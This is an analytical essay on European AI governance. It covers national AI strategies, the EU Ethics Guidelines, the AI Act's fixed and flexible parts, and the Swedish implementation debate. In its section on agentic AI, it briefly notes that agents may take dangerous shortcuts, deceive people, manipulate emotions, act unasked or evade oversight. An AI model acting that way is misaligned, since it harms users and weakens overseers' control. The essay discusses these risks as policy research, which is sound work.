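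Municipal projects in Denmark and Sweden had already tested these values. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe tried to combine data from public registers to identify children at risk of neglect, but put the project on hold after it became public. In Sweden, the municipality of Trelleborg faced legal challenges over its automated handling of social benefits. Larsson and colleagues suggest that such cases could mean either that the values failed or that people still defend them, as the public debate shows.

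### What the dates show

Finland, Sweden and Denmark published their strategies before the final Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, so the Guidelines cannot have influenced them. Even so, Finland was already writing about trust at length in 2017, and Sweden wanted AI to be ethical, safe and transparent in 2018. The other six governments published after the Guidelines, but the Czech and Dutch governments prioritised other things over them.

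Shared values, rather than EU influence, are one possible explanation, and the Polish case supports it. The Polish experts' paper of November 2018 already contained fairness, explicability and transparency, five months before the Guidelines. Afterwards, mainly the vocabulary and structure changed. Portugal is better evidence for EU influence, because ethics was much less prominent in its 2017 report. However, that report was about digital skills in general, and public debate about AI had moved on in the meantime.

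Strategies written before the Guidelines are hard to separate from those written after, because Danish and Czech officials could have used the expert group's draft of December 2018. The Czech strategy also came out only four weeks after the final text, too soon for a thorough revision. But if the draft had been influential, one would expect clearer signs of it in the Danish strategy, where Robinson found a single use of "trustworthy".

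Member states may also have influenced the EU's approach. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finn, chaired the expert group, and af Malmborg credited Finland with partly driving the European approach through him. Larsson and colleagues acknowledge that links between the drafters of EU documents and participants in national debates may have mattered, but they do not trace them. The EU was also not the only international source, as the Polish government gave almost as much weight to the OECD's principles.

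The assessors were also close to the Guidelines. The European Liberal Forum's *AI in the EU*, the programme for a webinar on 14 May 2020, lists Heintz as lecturer on the expert group's work, Larsson as moderator and project leader, and Zaza as discussant. Their closeness to the Guidelines could have made them quicker to see its influence, though Zaza still found that economic aims came first in the case he assessed.

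Norway and Poland clearly borrowed from the Ethics Guidelines, since the seven requirements appear in their strategies. It is harder to say what either government would have written without them. Finding out would require earlier drafts from several countries or interviews with the officials who wrote them, and only the Norwegian chapter used such interviews.

### Is trustworthiness a competitive advantage?

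Several governments hoped that trustworthy AI would pay. Norway's minister for digitalisation called it a possible "vital competitive advantage", and Dutch ministers compared it to wind and solar power as a future export. Larsson and colleagues gave three arguments for this hope:

1. **Value from data.** Analysing data creates more value than merely holding it, much as refining oil does. A region with its own AI industry gains income and jobs and depends less on others.
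2. **Attracting companies.** Data cross borders easily, and the EU can do little in practice about misuse abroad. If it encourages innovative companies to set up in Europe, they are more likely to follow its rules.
3. **Better data.** People who trust a system may share more data and change their behaviour less when they know it is observing them. The data then have fewer gaps and errors.

The first is an argument for having an AI industry, whether trustworthy or not. Europe has done poorly at building one. Sweden's AI Commission (2024), which the government appointed in December 2023, cited Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness to show that the EU tends to lag behind in AI. American and Chinese companies owned the ten largest AI platforms in the EU. But the commission also thought that most of AI's value comes from using it, so Europe can gain a good deal from systems built elsewhere.

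The second argument has held up less well. According to the AI Commission, EU rules on AI and data had led companies to delay or cancel several AI services. In those cases, regulation kept products out, at least for a time, instead of attracting their makers. This also weakens the premise that Europe has little influence over companies abroad, since these companies evidently took its rules into account.

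The third argument is the most specific, and a researcher could test it. For example, they could offer patients stronger or weaker safeguards and count how many agree to share their records. Larsson and colleagues included no such test. The argument also fits health records better than large language models, whose developers take much of their text from the open web.

None of this proves that ethical demands caused Europe's lag. In 2020, four years before the AI Act was adopted, Larsson and colleagues noted that the EU had no technology giants. The AI Commission wanted rules that were friendlier to innovation, but it also pointed to shortages of computing power, skills and risk capital. It remains unproven that trustworthy AI helps to win markets, but the case for it as protection against something like the Dutch benefits scandal does not depend on that.

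### Criticism of the Guidelines

Larsson and colleagues report two main criticisms, that ethical principles lack the procedural strength of law and that industry representatives had too much influence over how AI would be governed. The Dutch cases illustrate the first criticism. The court could stop SyRI because the European Convention on Human Rights, unlike the Guidelines, is binding.

Advice can prepare the way for law. In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper that proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of AI in sectors such as health care and transport. Critics, including the German government, wanted more levels of risk. Larsson and his co-editors observed that harms such as commercial surveillance can occur outside high-risk sectors. Still, the White Paper took up the expert group's concern with trust within a year of the Ethics Guidelines, and the AI Act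 eventually followed.

The expert group included more than industry, and its later Recommendations opposed the commercial surveillance of consumers, which the large platforms are unlikely to have asked for. But the group did not recommend giving regulators more capacity to enforce the law. That omission partly supports the critics, because better consumer protection rules do little if no authority has the staff to check compliance.

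The volume also cites a criticism by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed 22 sets of AI guidelines from around the world. About 80 per cent of them included values such as fairness, accountability and privacy, which tend to be the ones for which engineers already have technical solutions. Hardly any dealt with political propaganda or the hidden social and ecological harms of AI. The EU's seven requirements do include societal and environmental well-being, but the Portuguese case suggests that a government can adopt the general principles and leave out the demanding details.

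### Heintz's "CERN for AI" and the risk of fragmentation

In his commentary at the front of the volume, Fredrik Heintz called the European efforts "a great start" but "only a start". He argued that Europe cannot lead in regulating AI unless it also leads in developing it, and that leading in development takes long-term funding for basic research. He also wrote that European start-ups rarely grow large and that foreign investors tend to buy them.

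Heintz argued that passengers trust an airline pilot mainly because the pilot also wants to survive, whereas an AI system has nothing to lose and nobody can punish it. He therefore wanted humans to remain accountable and AI to meet the same requirements as people. He thought education was probably the biggest challenge, because working well with a computer is a different skill from working well without one.

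Heintz's best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would be a single physical centre large enough to compete with the major AI hubs outside Europe. Researchers would come for limited periods and then return home, spreading knowledge without permanently draining talent from other laboratories. Heintz gave no budget and did not explain why researchers would leave if the centre was as attractive as he hoped. He wanted politically neutral criteria for choosing the site, but neutrality might be hard to achieve. For example, Fortes, in the same volume, suggested Portugal for a similar centre proposed in the White Paper, partly because of its history as a nation of navigators.

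Heintz wanted scale because he saw too many modest initiatives. Larsson and his fellow editors had a related worry about policy. They wrote that national versions of EU ideas suit local conditions, but that strategies may diverge enough to fragment policy overall. The volume's chapters give some support for this. Norway, for example, adopted the expert group's definition of AI, while Portugal used a much looser one that covers most processing of large data sets. The same product could therefore count as AI in one country's strategy but not in the other's. This had little effect on companies while the strategies were only plans, but it would matter once governments wrote different laws. The AI Act later reduced that risk by setting common rules.

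### Swedish strategy since 2018

The Swedish strategy that Robinson criticised had the broad aim of making the country the world leader in using the opportunities of digital transformation. Six years later, the AI Commission found that Sweden was lagging behind. In the Global AI Index, published by the British company Tortoise Media, Sweden had fallen from 17th place in 2023 to 25th in 2024, out of 83 countries, behind Finland and Denmark. It ranked 57th on government strategy, which the AI Commission considered a crucial weakness. Such rankings depend on what their makers choose to measure, as the AI Commission partly conceded, but this one is consistent with Robinson's verdict on the 2018 text.

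The committee, chaired by the industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg, held more than 200 meetings with over 150 organisations and other interested parties. Its roadmap describes ten things a country needs to develop and use AI well. Electricity, computing power, telecoms networks and data come first. Ethics shares a heading with security, and the others include research, venture capital, skills and political leadership. One of the main proposals is an "AI Workshop", in which public bodies would develop systems together on shared infrastructure. The roadmap is far more concrete than the 2018 strategy, and the emphasis has moved from principles to capacity.

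The idea of human-centred AI persists in the work of the AI Commission, which wanted AI to be "a tool at the service of citizens" and regarded public knowledge as the first line of defence against misuse. Heintz was a member, and the Commission shared his concern with education and research in its roadmap. It argued that Sweden should build up its own capacity in key areas to be less vulnerable, but Sweden also needs continued access to the latest technology, which comes mostly from American platforms. The 2020 volume treated this dilemma only briefly.

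The AI Commission delivered the roadmap as advice to the government in November 2024, more than seven months before the deadline, because its members thought the political decisions could not wait.

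## The reports of 2023 to 2025 on whether EU law can keep up with AI

In 2023 the EU was still negotiating the AI Act while the technology it was meant to govern kept changing. Researchers call this the pacing problem, where technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Fixed rules give companies and citizens certainty about what the law requires, but they become outdated. Making the rules more flexible can help them keep up with the technology, but it reduces that certainty.

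Some old laws cope well with new technology. *Reglering av AI* (Larsson, 2023) gives the example of Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915, which still covers a bus ticket bought with a phone. That law has lasted because courts can apply its general principles to new cases. The AI Act is harder to keep current because it is written for a specific technology and attaches expensive duties to it.

### The 2023 report for Growth Analysis

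The question in the report's full title is whether AI regulation is too little too late or too much too early. Growth Analysis wanted a case study of the pacing problem and published it alongside another on drones and electric scooters. Larsson compared three drafts of the AI Act, from the European Commission, the Council (which represents national governments) and the European Parliament. He also held ten interviews, including with Heintz and Sweden's coordinator for the negotiations, mainly to check that he had understood the process.

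His main evidence is how the drafts changed after the arrival of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for such systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had about 100 million users two months later. By June 2023 Parliament had added duties for "foundation models", the large models that such services run on.

| Issue | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
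|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Broad, with a list of techniques | Narrower, still by technique | By what the system does | By what the system does |
| General-purpose AI | No separate rules | Some high-risk duties, details to follow | Duties for foundation models | Two tiers of duties for models |
| High-risk systems | Any system on a list of uses | Provider has some say | Only if the risk is significant | Provider can document an exception |
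| Sandboxes (supervised test schemes) | Optional | Optional | At least one per country | At least one per country |

Larsson points out that under the first timetable, the law would have been finished at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and would probably have worked badly for such general systems. This illustrates the pacing problem well. It also shows that legislators can react within about six months while a text is still open, so keeping up is harder once they have adopted it.

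The duties Parliament proposed for foundation models were mostly about documentation, for example of training data and energy use. Researchers at Stanford University checked ten providers against twelve of these requirements. Few disclosed whether their training data was copyrighted, and none explained which risks they had failed to reduce and why. Larsson concluded that the best-known models were far from complying. The study can't show whether the requirements were unrealistic or the companies merely secretive, though Larsson suspected that some kept quiet to make copyright claims harder.

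He doesn't plainly answer the question in the title. He quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who said it was not too early to regulate, and he describes the Act as an extremely ambitious bet. Documentation costs and unclear rules might discourage innovation, while discriminatory systems and disinformation might destroy the trust that AI depends on. The report measures neither effect. To support the first, he cites an earlier Growth Analysis study in which companies expressed concern about uncertain rules.

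The conclusions for Sweden are more definite, and most concern supervision:

- **Guidance:** authorities should help companies interpret the rules early. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection had already done so in a pilot with two health care providers that wanted to train a shared model without pooling patient data.
- **Knowledge:** each authority needs to understand what AI does in its own field.
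- **Cooperation:** the Act covers everything from discrimination to financial markets, so several authorities will probably have to work together.

Larsson based these partly on experience with the General Data Protection Regulation. An EU evaluation had found that enforcement varied between countries and that authorities followed up only a few of the many complaints, partly because they lacked money and technical skill. He also wanted more public funding for AI research and pointed to Norway, which had just committed one billion kroner over five years.

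### Where the Act is fixed and where it can change

After the EU adopted the Act, Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund examined its flexible parts more systematically in *Implications of Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). They found that these parts make the law less predictable and move power to the Commission and to standards organisations. In the summary of their first draft, *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (2024), they had called flexibility "unavoidable" and mentioned only the loss of predictability, although the shift of power was already in the 2023 report.

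The risk classes are the most fixed part of the AI Act. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment. It requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI alone. Because the classes depend mainly on how AI is used, not on the technique, a new kind of model doesn't automatically make them obsolete. The Act allows some flexibility by letting a provider document why its system, though on the high-risk list, poses no significant risk. This spares harmless products the full procedure, but it lets the company with the most to gain make the first judgement.

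Delegated acts let the Commission amend parts of the law without a new legislative process. To add a use to the high-risk list, for example, it consults national experts and adopts the change, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects in time. EU law allows this only for non-essential parts of an act. Larsson therefore objected to a provision in the 2021 draft that would have let the Commission extend the definition of AI, since it is hard to see how that definition could be non-essential in a law about AI. Such a change could have brought a developer's existing product under the law.

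The legislators removed that possibility. They chose a functional definition to avoid constant updates, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). So Larsson's best example no longer applies, though the Commission can still change the list of high-risk uses.

**Harmonised standards** supply technical detail that the Act leaves out. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for instance, but doesn't say how accurate. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing specifications, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. Specialists can revise a standard more easily than Parliament can revise a law. But Larsson reports that consumer and civil society groups object that they can't afford to take part in years of technical meetings, and that engineers should not settle questions of fundamental rights.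 The Ethics Guidelines didn't specify how large a gap between men's and women's scores is unfair, and that remains a political question even when the answer appears in a technical document.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. All providers have basic duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Flip or Flop*, Larsson and Hildén (2025) question whether a danger to society can be inferred from the amount of computation. The Commission can also change the threshold or classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Part of the system relies on a voluntary Code of Practice. Larsson and Hildén call the whole design "seemingly flexible, unpredictable, partly voluntary and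 somewhat random".

Calling the threshold "random" is a little harsh. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before it trains a model, but nobody can estimate the model's effects on society that early. Still, the threshold is only a proxy, and it becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. The Commission's power to change it is therefore hard to do without, even though it complicates planning.

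### The 2025 policy brief on AI agents

The next challenge was the AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In an 11-page brief for the European technology policy committee of the ACM, Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, concluded that the Act only partly addresses the risks. Larsson was one of the seven authors. They describe several sorts of risk:

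- **Control:** agents may develop unpredictably, interact with one another, take dangerous shortcuts towards badly specified goals, or deceive people.
- **Relationships:** people may become dependent on humanlike agents, which could manipulate their emotions.
- **The economy:** many people could lose their jobs, and a few companies could dominate markets.
- **Security and information:** criminals could use agents for cyberattacks and impersonation, and AI-generated content could feed back into later systems and amplify bias.

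"Systemic" has a wider meaning here than in the Act, where systemic risks are specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act's systemic-risk duties therefore fall on the company that made the model, but mass unemployment or emotional dependence could result from how thousands of other companies build agents on it and sell them.

The brief's main criticism is that the Act regulates AI as a static product. Jun Pang, a computer scientist who co-wrote the brief, explained in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026) that the rules assume people can understand and manage a system's behaviour once it is approved, whereas with an agent the difficulties start at that point. The university's article gives the example of an assistant that reminds someone to renew a document and also starts the process unasked. The brief recommends replacing the current approach with a "dynamic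 governance regime" in which oversight is continuous.

This criticism is partly overstated, since the Act already requires providers to manage the risks of high-risk systems throughout their life. It is more convincing when applied to agents that interact, because each provider can monitor its own product and still miss a problem that arises only between products from different companies.

The recommendation is also in tension with Larsson's other work. In 2023 he warned that too much flexibility could undermine legal certainty, but here he joined a call for more flexibility. The two positions are compatible if supervision changes faster than the duties do. For example, an authority could inspect agents every month against requirements that stay the same for years.

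### One agent, followed through the Act

Suppose a small company buys an AI assistant that books travel, drafts emails and organises files. A manager then tells it to go through 200 job applications and reject the weakest.

The assistant falls under the Act. The law doesn't mention agents as a category, but they meet every part of its definition of an AI system, as the data protection federation CEDPO explains in *Agentic AI*.

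The assistant's risk class is harder to establish, because it depends largely on the purpose the provider intended. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that a general agent's purpose cannot be usefully stated, because "helping users" is too broad to reveal any particular risk and anything narrower misdescribes the product. Few duties might apply to the assistant as sold, but the manager's use of it for recruitment is high-risk.

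The Act has a partial solution that Faroldi doesn't discuss. A company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on a provider's legal duties. Here they would fall on the small company, which knows far less about the agent than its developer does. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, advises providers to start by listing what the agent can do to the outside world, which data and systems it can reach, and whom it could affect. The list would be long for an assistant with access to a whole office computer.

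Whoever counts as the provider must then identify the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse. Faroldi sees two further obstacles to this. An agent can combine actions in ways no developer anticipated, and its actions change how likely and how serious the harm is. For example, reading a CV, looking up the applicant online and sending an email could together lead to a rejection based on something the employer had no right to consider, even though each action is harmless on its own.

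A person must also be able to oversee the system and stop it. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act for treating stopping as simple and oversight as mainly a matter of human attention. It argues that controlling agents also requires automatic logs and warnings of unusual behaviour. The assistant may have sent 50 rejections before the manager notices a problem.

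The rules for the underlying model help only partly. The Code of Practice treats the ability to act autonomously or evade oversight as a source of systemic risk. But according to Faroldi, who served on the Code's working group, most of its remedies, such as filtering inputs and outputs, suit systems that answer a question and then stop. The harm from an agent may lie in its whole sequence of actions.

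Faroldi proposes separate treatment for two kinds of agent. Standards for agents in closed settings, such as a coding agent in an isolated test environment, could measure how often the agent breaks defined limits. More general agents would have to recognise legal norms as reasons for action, as people do. The first proposal fits the existing Act and could go into a harmonised standard. But by Faroldi's own account, observers can't reliably tell whether an agent has accepted a norm or is merely complying with it, so a regulator could not tell whether the second proposal had worked.

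### Too burdensome or too weak?

Both complaints predate the Act. In June 2023 a group of executives and researchers warned in an open letter that the Act would damage competitiveness and innovation. That September more than 100 civil society organisations argued that companies would escape it by deciding for themselves that their systems were not high-risk. Larsson also reports Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson's view that Parliament's version would turn the law into a weapon against a few hand-picked companies.

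The two sides agree on more than they seem to. A vague duty can be both burdensome and weak, because honest companies spend money on lawyers while careless ones can get away with doing little. Tech Policy Press found that the duties for the most capable models already applied but remained vague, and it called for official guidance. The two sides disagree about whether the Act should require less or only state its requirements more clearly.

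The same lack of detail has disrupted the timetable. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the harmonised standards that companies needed in order to comply had been delayed to late 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The duties for high-risk systems would start once the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Even the starting date would therefore depend on the Commission, within those limits. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 could no longer be sure when the duties would apply, and people affected by high-risk systems faced a longer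 wait for protection. The dates in the current text of the Act may differ from those proposed.

### Supervision, and what Sweden has planned

Larsson's third text for policymakers, *Flexibly unpredictable* (Larsson, 2025), is a ten-page chapter in *Algorithmic Rule*, a book that the Foundation for European Progressive Studies published with a Swedish trade union. It updates an earlier chapter in Swedish. Larsson treats the AI Act as regulating "a moving target" and focuses on the questions that legislators postponed by leaving them to the Commission or to standards bodies. He concludes that public authorities need ways to build expertise, work together and explain both existing law and the coming requirements.

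This is close to his advice of 2023, but that report was for an agency concerned with economic growth, whereas the book is about AI and democracy, especially in public administration. Its editors, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, blame most AI scandals on institutions that were unprepared or failed to take responsibility, rather than on technology. If they are right, better-trained officials may prevent more harm than a more precise definition of AI would.

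A Swedish government inquiry, SOU 2025:101, has since examined which national rules the Act requires. It proposed at least one regulatory sandbox and a way for companies to test AI in real conditions outside the sandbox. The telecommunications, privacy and finance authorities would be able to charge for approving and supervising such tests. Larsson had suggested in 2023 that several authorities might share supervision, as another inquiry had proposed for the EU's law on digital services.

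In its official comment of 3 February, *Ang promemorian "Anpassningar till AI-förordningen"*, Growth Analysis (2026) supported the proposals but saw two possible obstacles to growth. One was that Swedish practice could become stricter or more bureaucratic than in comparable countries. Because the Act applies directly in every member state, this would happen more through officials' interpretation than through new laws. The 2020 volume had also raised concerns about fragmentation, and here the risk lies in supervision. The agency had no evidence that Sweden was already stricter, but it said the inquiry had no clear plan for comparing Swedish practice with that of other countries and asked the government to arrange regular comparisons.

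The other obstacle was the cost of testing. Sandboxes take a lot of resources, and large, established companies can join them more easily. Fees for tests outside a sandbox are hardest on small companies. Unclear instructions also produce many incomplete applications, which slow the process for everyone. Growth Analysis therefore wanted reasonable fees and clear procedures.

Larsson had raised a different doubt about sandboxes in 2023. If an authority excuses a developer from documenting its training data during a test, the developer may be unable to reconstruct the records when the product goes on sale. The agency's comment doesn't address this doubt. It cites two other Growth Analysis studies for its criticism of sandboxes, but not Larsson's, although David Birksjö, who managed Larsson's project, was one of the two analysts who presented the comment.
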